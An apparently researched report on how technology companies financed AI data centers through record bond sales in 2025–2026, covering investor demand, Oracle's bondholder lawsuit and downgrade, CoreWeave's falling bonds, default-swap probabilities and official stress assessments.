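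The funds that make many of today's private loans have about one dollar of debt for every dollar from their investors, according to Furman. Such a fund could lose half the value of its assets before its own lenders lost anything. It also has longer to repay its debt. Withdrawal limits, which Moody's Ratings treats as a danger, can also help because they save the fund from having to sell its loans in a panic, though they prevent investors from leaving when they want to.

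Furman is also reassured that lenders are worried. By November, investors were demanding a yield of about 15% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, so they did not consider the bonds safe. Investors who know they might lose money are less likely to have borrowed heavily against their investments. But nervous lenders can refuse to lend at all. CoreWeave and Oracle need new money to finish their data centers, and higher borrowing costs make them more likely to run out.

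Furman is therefore arguing that lenders could manage the loss if the weaker borrowers failed, not that these borrowers are safe. The amounts make this plausible. Oracle's long-term debt after its September sale and CoreWeave's liabilities add up to about $200 billion. If both companies failed and creditors recovered only 20%, about what bond investors recovered from the telecom industry, the loss would be about $160 billion, or about 1% of the value of the US corporate bond market. A few lenders could still be in serious trouble if they held a large part of the debt.

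The calculation leaves out OpenAI, whose failure could bring down several other companies at once. In November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" or "guarantee" for financing data centers. A guarantee would shift some of the lenders' possible losses to taxpayers. After criticism from politicians and others, Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI was not seeking federal guarantees for its own data centers.

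### Higher interest rates even if AI succeeds

Technology companies' borrowing could also affect the economy even if nothing goes wrong at the companies. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, warned in January that companies and the US government would be competing for the same investors. Ma reported that forecasts of investment-grade bond sales in 2026 went as high as $2.25 trillion, while the federal deficit was close to $2 trillion. The government and companies might both have to pay higher yields to attract enough buyers, and mortgage rates tend to rise with long-term government yields. An extra tenth of a percentage point costs about $400 a year on a $400,000 mortgage.

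This argument doesn't depend on a fall in share prices or on any defaults, so the strength of Alphabet's and Meta's finances doesn't refute it. If anything, strong companies can keep borrowing for longer. But technology companies are responsible for only part of the pressure. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers and related companies to raise about $400 billion in the US investment-grade market in 2026, up from $170 billion in 2025, according to City AM. That $230 billion increase is little more than a tenth of the federal deficit. Slok's comparison also overstates the competition from companies, because much of the $2.25 trillion would replace old bonds, and investors could reinvest the repayments.

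## 2026: how much technology companies borrowed after the record quarter

Technology companies very probably broke the $108.7 billion record, set in the fourth quarter of 2025, in the first quarter of 2026. Moody's Analytics does not appear to have published later figures from the same series, so the evidence comes from other counts, which are not directly comparable.

SIFMA's count is the most useful because SIFMA defines "high technology" the same way every quarter. It shows technology companies' US bond sales rising by more than a third, from about $74 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to about $101 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Moody's Analytics probably also counts non-dollar bonds, which SIFMA seems to leave out. Adding $8 billion of those to SIFMA's first-quarter total would bring it above the record $108.7 billion, and the hyperscalers alone seem to have sold several times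 $8 billion of non-dollar bonds by the middle of May.

Hyperscalers sold about $90 billion of bonds in the last four months of 2025 and about $152 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. Subtracting Oracle's $18 billion September sale from the 2025 figure leaves about $72 billion for the fourth quarter. The 2026 figure is more than twice that and falls within two quarters, so hyperscalers must have sold more bonds in at least one of those quarters than in the fourth quarter of 2025.

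Borrowing then seems to have slowed. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue just over $305 billion in 2026. That would leave about $153 billion for the last seven and a half months, or $20 billion a month, down from $34 billion a month earlier in the year. At that pace they would issue about $61 billion a quarter, not far below their total in the record quarter.

### The largest sales of 2026

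After a fairly quiet start to January, Oracle raised $30 billion in February, more than it raised from bonds in all of 2025. Some of the $30 billion may have come from shares, because the company had said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year from a mix of debt and equity (Gerut, 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*). By the end of February, Oracle had raised at least 60% of that target.

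Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds the same month, and a £1 billion 100-year bond. These sales and Oracle's account for about a third of the $152 billion that the hyperscalers had raised by mid-May. The remaining $100 billion or so includes Amazon's very large sale in March. Amazon sold another $25 billion in July, compared with $15 billion in November 2025.

The chipmaker Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds on 15 June. It was the company's largest bond sale and its first since 2021, with seven parts maturing as late as 2056, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). Nvidia is not a hyperscaler, so most of the "Big Tech" totals that journalists quote exclude this sale, but an industry-wide count like that of Moody's Analytics would include it.

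By 26 October, companies of all kinds had sold $1.76 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States, according to Bloomberg figures in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). That narrowly beat the annual record of about $1.75 trillion, set in 2020, with more than two months to go. Like the quarterly technology record, the new annual record is not adjusted for inflation. The 2020 total would be worth more than $2 trillion today.

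Some of the biggest AI financings under way in late October would not count as technology companies' own bonds at all:

- SpaceX, the rocket company, had agreed to a financing of about $40 billion for AI chips. An entity managed by Apollo would sell bonds, use the money to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to SpaceX for about five years.
- Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone had lined up $63 billion for a new entity that would buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. About $43.5 billion of this was to be debt with first claim on repayment.

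Together these two deals come to about $103 billion, nearly as much as the $108.7 billion of bonds technology companies issued in the record quarter. The SpaceX deal had not closed when Ehsan described it, and the banks were still arranging the debt for the other. But if companies increasingly finance equipment this way, the total value of technology companies' own bonds will understate how much investors are lending for AI.

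Meta, whose $30 billion bond sale had set off the borrowing rush a year earlier, was planning to sell up to $95 billion of shares. It was apparently now willing to reduce existing shareholders' stakes to raise money it would never have to repay.

### Why companies borrowed in other currencies

Morgan Stanley thinks the hyperscalers have been selling bonds outside the dollar market to reach more investors, according to the Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. An American bond fund that already owns a lot of Alphabet's debt may not want to buy more, or may not be allowed to under its rules. A British pension fund that pays its members in pounds may own none, because dollar bonds would expose it to changes in the exchange rate.

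Many foreign investors accept that exposure, and Gerut reports that they bought about $304 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025. Bonds in euros or pounds let the companies borrow from investors who don't accept it, without adding to the supply that American funds have to absorb.

No source gives a total for these sales, but two counts allow an estimate. Vanguard, which seems to count only dollar bonds, puts the hyperscalers' sales at $132 billion up to 31 July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Subtracting Amazon's $25 billion in July leaves at most $107 billion by mid-May. Eufinger and Sakasai's count, which seems to cover all currencies, was already $152 billion by then. The difference suggests that the hyperscalers raised about $45 billion, or 30% of the total, in other currencies.

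The same comparison for 2025 gives about $16 billion, or 14%. The 2026 figure could be a few billion dollars too high if Oracle's $30 billion includes shares, but technology companies were clearly raising much more money in other currencies than before.

### The 100-year bond and other long maturities

Most hyperscaler bonds have maturities of more than five years, according to the BIS, and many run for 30 or 40. A company that borrows for 40 years fixes its interest cost for that long and doesn't have to find new lenders during a crisis. The main buyers of very long bonds are life insurers and corporate pension funds, which have promised to pay people decades from now. If they bought five-year bonds, they would have to reinvest the money repeatedly at interest rates they can't predict.

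Alphabet sold a £1 billion 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades. Axios lists IBM, Coca-Cola and Walt Disney as earlier issuers, all about 30 years ago. Alphabet borrowed even though it had $126.8 billion of cash at the end of 2025, against $46.5 billion of long-term debt.

Most of the value of a 100-year bond lies in its earlier interest payments. If a £1 billion bond pays 6% a year and investors require a yield of 6%, the £1 billion due at the end is worth only about £3 million today, because £3 million invested at 6% would grow to roughly £1 billion by then. Everything the company pays after the first 50 years, including the final repayment, accounts for about 5% of the bond's price. Buyers therefore need to believe that Alphabet will pay its debts for several decades, but its survival for a full century matters much less to them.

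For the same reason, a 100-year bond is only slightly more sensitive to interest rates than a 30-year one. If the required yield rose from 6% to 7%, the 100-year bond would lose about 14% of its price, and a 30-year bond with the same coupon would lose about 12%.

The bond gives Alphabet close to permanent funding. The company pays interest each year, and inflation will probably make the final repayment trivial. The risk is that Alphabet will still be paying for data centers long after they are obsolete.

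Morgan Stanley found that chipmakers, by contrast, increasingly use shorter deals that they repay gradually. The reasoning behind SpaceX's five-year lease is similar, since lenders who rely on chips want their money back while the chips are still useful.

### Annual totals and what they include

The totals for 2026 range from $132 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers and periods.

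| Source | What the total covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | Five hyperscalers, apparently dollar bonds only | To 31 July | $132 billion |
| Eufinger and Sakasai | Five hyperscalers, apparently all currencies | To mid-May | about $152 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, in the Baltimore Star | AI-related debt worldwide | To 31 May | nearly $236 billion |
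| Bank of England | Six hyperscalers, including SpaceX | Full-year forecast | over $305 billion |
| Unnamed market estimate | AI-related debt | 2026 | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt related to "advanced computing" | To October | over $680 billion |

The $305 billion figure comes from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that adding chipmakers and data center operators would bring the total above the borrowing of some large governments, including Britain's.

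The $599 billion figure is harder to trace because EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) attributes it only to "a market estimate". The figure is plausible, since the article also gives a range of $570 billion to $680 billion for broad measures that include junk bonds. But its source and scope are unknown, so it is weak evidence of anything more precise.

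The largest figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 13 November. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that debt issuance related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion for all of 2023. The measure includes Rule 144A securities, which are private bonds that only large institutions can buy, so SpaceX's chip financing would count once the bonds were sold. The measure excludes more restricted private placements and therefore misses part of the private credit market.

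Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese article on the Fed's report. The article also mentions funding the build-out through structured credit and project finance, which are loans and bonds whose repayment depends on a particular pool of assets or a single project.

AI's reported share of the bond market also varies widely because the totals differ. The Bank of England's $305 billion is about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Vanguard puts the five hyperscalers at 11% of the US investment-grade market up to July, nearly double their 6% share in 2025. The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, because it counts many more AI borrowers and excludes banks and other financial companies from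 the market total.

### How the early forecasts turned out

In March, Gerut reported that Wall Street estimates for AI-related bonds in 2026 ranged from $100 billion to $300 billion. Those estimates were far too low, since Morgan Stanley had counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt by the end of May, and the hyperscalers alone seem likely to exceed $300 billion for the year.

John Atkins, who edits PitchBook's coverage of US bonds, told Axios in February that new bonds in 2026 could total $500 billion. If Atkins meant only the hyperscalers, as the article implies, the figure was almost $200 billion too high. It was much closer to the total for all AI borrowers.

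Morgan Stanley's January forecast that hyperscalers and related companies would borrow about $400 billion in the US investment-grade market has been more accurate. EconoTimes puts AI-related investment-grade issuance in 2026 at about $368 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies.

In June, the bank forecast more than $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide for the year. Borrowers would reach that total by continuing at the pace of the first five months, about $47 billion a month. The Federal Reserve's measure had passed $570 billion by October, but it may be broader than the bank's.

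The lower forecasts failed partly because spending plans kept growing. At the start of 2025, analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026 to be $296 billion, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. By mid-May 2026 they expected more than $690 billion, and the consensus that Vanguard used at the end of July was $777 billion. A forecaster who correctly predicted what share of this spending the companies would borrow could still have been wrong by hundreds of billions of dollars.

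### How much of the spending debt covers

Vanguard's figures allow a comparison of the hyperscalers' bond sales with their capital expenditure. For 2026, the table uses EconoTimes' full-year range, which may include bonds in other currencies.

| Year | Bonds sold | Capital expenditure | Bonds sold per $100 of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50 billion | $97 billion | $52 |
| 2021 | $41.7 billion | $131 billion | $32 |
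| 2022 | $47.9 billion | $159 billion | $30 |
| 2023 | $17.2 billion | $154 billion | $11 |
| 2024 | $20.1 billion | $241 billion | $8 |
| 2025 | $93.3 billion | $416 billion | $22 |
| 2026 (estimates) | $228–296 billion | $777 billion | $29–38 |

The ratio has risen sharply since 2024, but it was higher in 2020, when low interest rates gave even companies with plenty of cash a reason to borrow. It is therefore a poor measure of how much companies depend on lenders.

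In 2025, the five companies' capital expenditure was about 72% of the operating cash flow Bank of America expected them to have. In 2026, it will take almost all of their operating cash flow, according to Eufinger and Sakasai. The companies must then pay for nearly everything else by borrowing, selling shares or using their savings.

So most of the money for data centers still comes from customers, even in 2026. But unless cash flow grows too, the companies will have to fund any further increase in spending from other sources. The Federal Reserve similarly found that strong cash flows had limited the hyperscalers' need for debt until this year. In June, the BIS also concluded that AI spending was outpacing the companies' earnings and free cash flow and that some were borrowing to cover the gap, as Fortune (2026) reported.

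Refinancing cannot explain most of the year's bond sales. The five hyperscalers owed roughly $420 billion when Gerut wrote in March. In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said that the debt of seven large AI companies, the hyperscalers plus Broadcom and Nvidia, would probably exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. If the hyperscalers had only been replacing old bonds, Broadcom and Nvidia would have to owe about $380 billion between them. That is hard to believe, because Nvidia had sold no bonds for almost five years before June.

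The averages hide large differences among the five companies. Eufinger and Sakasai expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be about twice its operating cash flow, so it would have to raise around half of what it invested from outside, even if it paid no dividends and repaid none of the interest-bearing debt coming due. Amazon's capital expenditure would also exceed its operating cash flow. Alphabet and Meta would have a little cash left after capital expenditure, and only Microsoft would have plenty.

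These estimates date from May. The consensus forecast for spending has since risen by up to $87 billion, more than the hyperscalers sold in bonds in any year from 2020 to 2024. Meta's plan to sell shares suggests that its small surplus was no longer enough.

### Borrowing in 2027

Analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to reach $1.08 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.15 trillion and $1.19 trillion a year until 2030. If they sold as many bonds per $100 of spending as in 2026, they would issue about $320 billion to $410 billion in 2027. Faster growth in cash flow, more share sales or more leasing through separate entities would reduce that amount.

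The Bank of England also expects AI companies to need more outside money in 2027 and to raise it from more sources, including private credit, risky corporate loans and the stock market. If so, ordinary bond sales could level off while total borrowing for AI continues to grow.

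## February to November 2026: what investors demanded for buying the bonds

Investors kept buying hyperscaler bonds throughout 2026, but by the summer they wanted more yield. Their orders fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice the amount on offer in July, according to figures from Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026). The same ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about 0.5.

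The February ratio was normal for these companies. The ratios for their bond sales in late 2025 ranged from 4.2 for Meta to 5.3 for Amazon.

The fall since then probably overstates the loss of real demand, because investors stop inflating their orders once they expect to get all the bonds they order. Apollo also arranges private financing for AI equipment, which benefits when companies find it harder to sell ordinary bonds. But individual bond sales over the summer show the same trend as Slok's figures.

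### Oracle's sale in February and Amazon's in July

Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds on 2 February and drew record demand, although its debt had been trading like junk-rated debt for weeks. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) attributes the demand to Oracle's announcement the day before that it would also raise about $25 billion by selling shares. Shareholders would therefore carry part of the risk of its data centers.

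Bank of America's analysts stressed that Oracle had told investors how much it would borrow and when, according to Fortune (2026). Even Meta's bonds gained, with their spread narrowing by about three basis points, because investors had less reason to fear a large, unexpected supply of new debt.

Amazon surprised investors in July with a $25 billion bond sale, only four months after its previous one. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March. Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back" and that the sale made future borrowing by AI companies even harder to predict.

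Much of the fall in Amazon's ratio of orders to bonds on offer came from the larger size of the sale. In November 2025, investors ordered about $80 billion of its bonds when it was selling $15 billion. In July 2026, they ordered about $62.5 billion, roughly a fifth less, while the amount on offer rose by two-thirds.

Amazon offered 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds to attract enough buyers. This extra yield, called a new-issue concession, is the amount by which a new bond's yield exceeds that of the same company's existing bonds. Suppose a company's existing 30-year bonds yield 6%, and it sells new ones at 6.2%. If the new bonds soon trade at a 6% yield, their price rises from $1,000 to about $1,028, giving the buyers a quick profit.

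The existing bonds can fall in price instead. Nobody will pay full price for a 30-year bond yielding 6% when the same company is offering 6.2%. For an old $1,000 bond to yield 6.2% as well, its price has to drop to about $973, a loss of more than five months' interest. A concession therefore costs the company's earlier lenders money, which may make them more cautious next time.

### Alphabet's concession in August

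Alphabet also had to offer a large concession to complete its August sale, according to research by the bank BNY cited in *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a September Reuters article carried by KSL. This is more surprising than Amazon's difficulty, because Microsoft is the only hyperscaler with a higher credit rating than Alphabet.

The sale came soon after Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that the news rattled some investors. One bad quarter hardly threatens Alphabet's ability to repay, but it suggests the company will need to borrow again.

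Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said some hyperscaler bond sales had attracted fewer orders than investors were used to seeing for bonds from such well-known companies, and some of the bonds had traded poorly afterward. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some AA-rated AI companies were paying spreads closer to those of BBB-rated companies.

SpaceX fared worse. It sold $25 billion of bonds days after listing its shares in June, and by mid-July the bonds yielded about as much as junk bonds, Ma reported.

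Some investors want safer terms as well as higher yields. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, says in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that lenders prefer finished data centers, faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral (Brill, 2026). These terms matter most in deals like Hyperion, where repayment depends on a particular building and its tenant.

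### Why spreads can widen without fear of default

The portfolio managers quoted by KSL were worried about how much the hyperscalers would borrow and how little warning the companies would give. They did not think the hyperscalers were in danger of default.

A steady supply of new bonds gives investors a reason to wait. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than it expected for 2026. An investor who expects Meta to return in three months with a higher yield can keep the cash until then. Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said many investors were holding cash so they could buy later if spreads widened. Brill was also holding money back. When enough investors wait, companies have to offer higher yields immediately to sell their bonds.

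Many funds can put only a certain share of their money into any one company's debt, and those that reach the limit can't buy more. A $10 billion fund with a 2% limit, for example, can hold at most $200 million of one company's bonds. If it already owns $190 million of Meta's bonds, it can buy only $10 million more, however safe Meta is and however much yield it offers. Meta must then find other buyers, who may be less keen.

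Some institutions are approaching their limits faster because they add debt from data center financing vehicles to the debt of the technology company behind them, Loren Moran of Wellington Management explained. If the fund in the example also held $20 million of Hyperion bonds, it would have $210 million of exposure to Meta and would be over its limit. Such a fund counts Hyperion's debt toward its limit for Meta even though Meta can keep that debt off its balance sheet.

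Surprise bond sales make both problems worse. A fund that knows Amazon will borrow $25 billion in July can leave room for it in the spring. Without warning, the fund may have to sell something else or not buy the bonds. Elfner said managers can plan for even large borrowing programs if companies give clear guidance, but an unexpected sale a few months after the last one can raise the yield investors demand on future sales. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists made a similar complaint in October about poorly signaled borrowing that will last for years.

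These explanations fit companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, but they don't rule out worries about repayment in the long run. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory mentioned both the coming supply of bonds and the lack of evidence that the spending will earn a good return. If the return is poor, the companies will have more debt and less income to repay it, so the heavy borrowing could lead to credit problems later.

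### What the wider spread costs

In September, AI-related companies paid an average spread of about 115 basis points, according to Goldman Sachs. The average for the whole investment-grade market was 78, according to an ICE BofA index. The difference of 37 basis points would cost a company borrowing $10 billion an extra $37 million a year, or about $1.1 billion over 30 years.

The comparison is rough because two different firms compiled the averages. Hyperscalers also sell many long bonds, which usually have wider spreads than short ones, so part of the difference may be unrelated to AI.

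Two facts suggest that the true penalty is larger. Most hyperscalers have better credit ratings than the average investment-grade company, so investors would normally accept a narrower spread from them. The market average of 78 basis points also includes the AI companies. If they make up 14.5% of the market, as they do in JPMorgan's index, other companies pay an average of about 72, and the gap is 43 basis points.

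The richest companies can still easily afford wider spreads, so Meta is unlikely to cancel a data center because of them. But they have already reduced the value of Meta's earlier bonds, which investors bought at narrower spreads.

### The bondholders' case against Oracle

Investors worry about repayment as well as the supply of bonds when lending to Oracle, the weakest of the five hyperscalers. Some investors who bought its $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 think it should have told them more.

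The Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan and other bondholders sued Oracle on 14 January 2026. The other defendants include Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, its former chief executive, Safra Catz, and 16 banks that managed the bond sale. On 2 December, Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026). He has not decided whether the allegations are true.

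One of the bondholders' allegations is that the sale documents were misleading because they warned that Oracle "may" take on more debt when it was already planning to do so. Oracle took out $38 billion of bank loans roughly seven weeks later to finance data centers in Wisconsin and Texas. A bond buyer who knew about those loans in advance would probably have demanded a higher yield.

The bondholders also say Oracle concealed its dependence on OpenAI. At the end of August 2025, Oracle had $455.3 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, and the bondholders allege that about two-thirds of it, $300 billion, came from OpenAI. Oracle had attributed the jump in contracted revenue to "certain significant cloud contracts". According to an account of the decision that Ehsan cites, the judge wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth".

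Oracle may be able to argue that buyers already knew about the OpenAI deal, which became public in the same month as the sale. But it still has not said how much of its contracted revenue, now $664 billion, depends on OpenAI. The next stage of the case could force Oracle to hand over internal documents about the contract.

The bondholders have less to prove than they would in a fraud case. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they generally need to show that the documents contained an important false statement or omission, but not that anyone intended to deceive them. The later fall in the price of Oracle's bonds does not prove their case, which depends on what the documents should have disclosed at the time.

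### Oracle's downgrade and its credit default swaps

In December 2025, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the company was committed to keeping its investment-grade rating. S&P cut that rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July 2026. The agency said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend up front on AI, according to 赵's Chinese market report, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

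The premium on Oracle's five-year credit default swaps closed at a record 198 basis points on 27 March, above its peak in the 2008 financial crisis. It matched that level in mid-July and then rose to 212.

By 4 December, the annual premium for insuring Oracle's debt had reached 385 basis points, or almost $385,000 for $10 million of debt, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. In September 2025, investors had lent to Oracle for five years at a spread of only 75 basis points.

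Banks that make construction loans for Oracle's data centers have bought some of these swaps to limit their possible losses, Treasury & Risk (2025) reported, so not all of the demand comes from traders betting that Oracle will fail. Traders exchanged about $9.2 billion of Oracle swaps in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier.

Oracle's swaps have also become a way to bet against AI borrowing in general. When the premium reached its March record, John Lloyd of Janus Henderson called them a key indicator of AI risk in the credit market. He thought the premium had risen because of how much debt AI infrastructure would require, not because investors thought poorly of Oracle's business, according to GMT8 Press.

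That explanation was less convincing in December than in March. On 4 December, the premium rose by 21 basis points and Oracle's shares fell by 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. The news gave investors a reason to doubt that OpenAI, Oracle's largest known customer, could pay its bills, and was unrelated to the supply of Oracle's bonds.

Oracle's bonds maturing in 2031 yielded 8.47% that day. Part of the yield reflects the rise in government bond yields during 2026. If comparable Treasuries yielded about 5%, Oracle's spread was around 3.5 percentage points, wider than the average junk bond spread in October.

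### CoreWeave's bonds fall to 81 cents on the dollar

Lenders can turn quickly against a weaker company, as they did with CoreWeave. In April 2026 it sold $2.75 billion of bonds with a 9.75% coupon, and strong demand let it increase the size of the sale. On 14 October those bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell by 15.5% the same day.

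In June 2026, Applied Digital, which was building a data center for CoreWeave to use, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7%, down from 10% in November 2025. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, treated this as a fall in CoreWeave's own costs, but Applied Digital was the borrower. CoreWeave's own bonds issued that month yielded 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

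CoreWeave is at risk when it needs new money, either to build more or to repay maturing debt. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, said of such companies that "you can't refinance it at 15%". Replacing the $2.75 billion at 15% instead of 9.75% would add about $144 million a year in interest. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June.

CoreWeave replied that its contracts with customers more than covered its debts and that it was confident of its funding. S&P rates it in the B category, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said its bonds were trading more like those rated CCC, a lower grade of junk. The selling continued after October, and by 6 November another CoreWeave bond, maturing in 2032, yielded more than 16%, according to CNBC figures cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

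### How a swap premium becomes a probability of default

In October, the price of CoreWeave's credit default swaps implied a more than 60% chance that the company would default within five years, according to The Economist, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case* (Ma, 2026) reports that the premium on the swaps was 1,145 basis points by 24 October. A standard calculation from that premium gives a similar probability of default.

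Suppose an investor sells default insurance on $100 of CoreWeave's debt for $11.45 a year. If CoreWeave defaults, its lenders might recover $40, the usual assumption for unsecured debt, and the seller must pay the other $60. Over many such contracts, the seller breaks even if defaults occur at a rate of 19.1% a year, which is $11.45 divided by $60.

The seller stops collecting premiums when a company defaults, which can happen at any moment, so the calculation applies the 19.1% rate continuously. Out of 100 identical companies, about 83 would survive the first year and about 39 all five. The chance of default within five years is 1 − e^(−0.191 × 5), or 61%.

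The same method gives these results for other companies and dates in 2026:

| Company | Date | Five-year premium | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22 October | 115 basis points | 9% |
| Oracle | 27 March | 198 basis points | 15% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 basis points | 27% |
| CoreWeave | End of June | 547 basis points | 37% |
| CoreWeave | 12 October | 881 basis points | 52% |
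| CoreWeave | By 24 October | 1,145 basis points | 61% |

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed recovery. If lenders expected to get back only 20%, about what bond investors recovered from the telecom industry, CoreWeave's figure would fall to 51%. It falls because the calculation holds the premium fixed, and when each default costs the seller more, fewer defaults are enough to explain that premium. With a 60% recovery, the figure would rise to 76%.

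The method also assumes that the risk of default is the same every year, but a company with a large repayment due in 2028 might be quite safe until then and in serious danger afterward.

The most doubtful assumption is that the premium covers only expected losses. Sellers also want compensation for the risk of large losses at a bad time, and banks that need protection may pay more than the risk seems to justify. If only half of CoreWeave's premium covered expected losses, its chance of default would be 38%. The 9% chance for Meta is especially hard to take literally, because Meta could still cover most of its spending from its own cash flow.

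The figures are better for comparing companies, or the same company at different times, than for predicting how many will fail. By these figures, investors consider CoreWeave far riskier than Oracle, and both much riskier than they did in the summer.

### Companies outside AI can still borrow easily

Strong companies with no close connection to AI were borrowing on good terms in September. The insurance broker Aon attracted $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds, which allowed it to cut the spread on its 30-year bonds by 35 basis points during the sale. Moran also pointed to pharmaceutical and insurance companies that had needed little or no concession.

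Investors' reluctance to buy AI debt may have helped companies outside AI, because a fund manager who has reached the limit on Meta's bonds, or is waiting for a better price, still has money to invest. Late in 2025, Peter Higgins of Shelton Capital warned that companies outside AI could struggle if savers pulled money out of bond funds while technology companies kept borrowing. By September 2026 the funds still had cash, and much of it was going to companies outside AI.

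The average investment-grade spread barely moved in the autumn. Brill wrote on 30 November that it was still in the high 70s of basis points and that heavy borrowing had "not impacted the broader market". His firm may own the debt he writes about, but index figures from September support his account. He also noted that high overall yields were attracting buyers, so the narrow spread may partly reflect the appeal of government bond yields as well as confidence in companies.

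The average spread on CCC bonds, which are issued by the weakest borrowers, rose from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 in mid-October, while the average for all junk bonds was 3.16. Stephanie Link of Hightower Advisors said the damage was mostly "contained" to the most vulnerable companies.

AI borrowing is not clearly to blame for the CCC companies' trouble, because higher interest rates hurt any company that has to refinance a lot of debt. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in September for the first time since 2023, and ten-year Treasury yields reached about 5.2% in October. The average junk bond yielded about 8.1% in mid-October, and roughly five percentage points of that came from government yields.

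A further downgrade of Oracle could spread the strain more directly. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index, more than any other company outside finance. If it lost investment-grade status, many funds would have to sell, and junk bond investors would have to absorb the debt, leaving other junk borrowers to compete with Oracle for their money. In July, Moody's Ratings still rated Oracle one step higher than S&P did, so the agencies disagreed about whether it was on the edge of junk.

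## 2026: official assessments and estimates of possible losses

A severe crash in AI shares would cost lenders to the industry about $60 billion to $140 billion and shareholders roughly 100 times as much, according to a stress test that Stefan Hepp describes for Chicago Booth. The Bank of England and the Federal Reserve both grew more concerned about AI financing during 2026, largely because of commitments that companies do not report as debt. Some economists also argued that the borrowing was raising interest rates for everyone, even without defaults.

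### The Chicago Booth stress test

Hepp examined how much financing depends on continued demand for AI computing. The debts in his analysis total about $1.07 trillion.

| Type of debt | Amount | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | about $520 billion | The whole company's cash flow |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | about $250 billion | Tenants' payments at particular sites |
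| Private credit | about $200 billion | Varies |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion | Particular pools of assets |
| Loans to specialist computing companies | about $35 billion | Customers' payments, with chips and other assets as collateral |

The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because private loans are hard to observe. He leaves out leases that have not started, as well as support from suppliers such as Nvidia, which he thinks nobody can measure reliably.

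The test assumes that AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. Hepp chose that range to represent severe stress and does not say how likely it is. If the Magnificent Seven bore the whole loss, they would fall by 46% to 65% from their January 2026 value. He mentions two July events that showed how quickly expectations can change. A Chinese laboratory released a free AI model that came close to the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce demand for paid computing.

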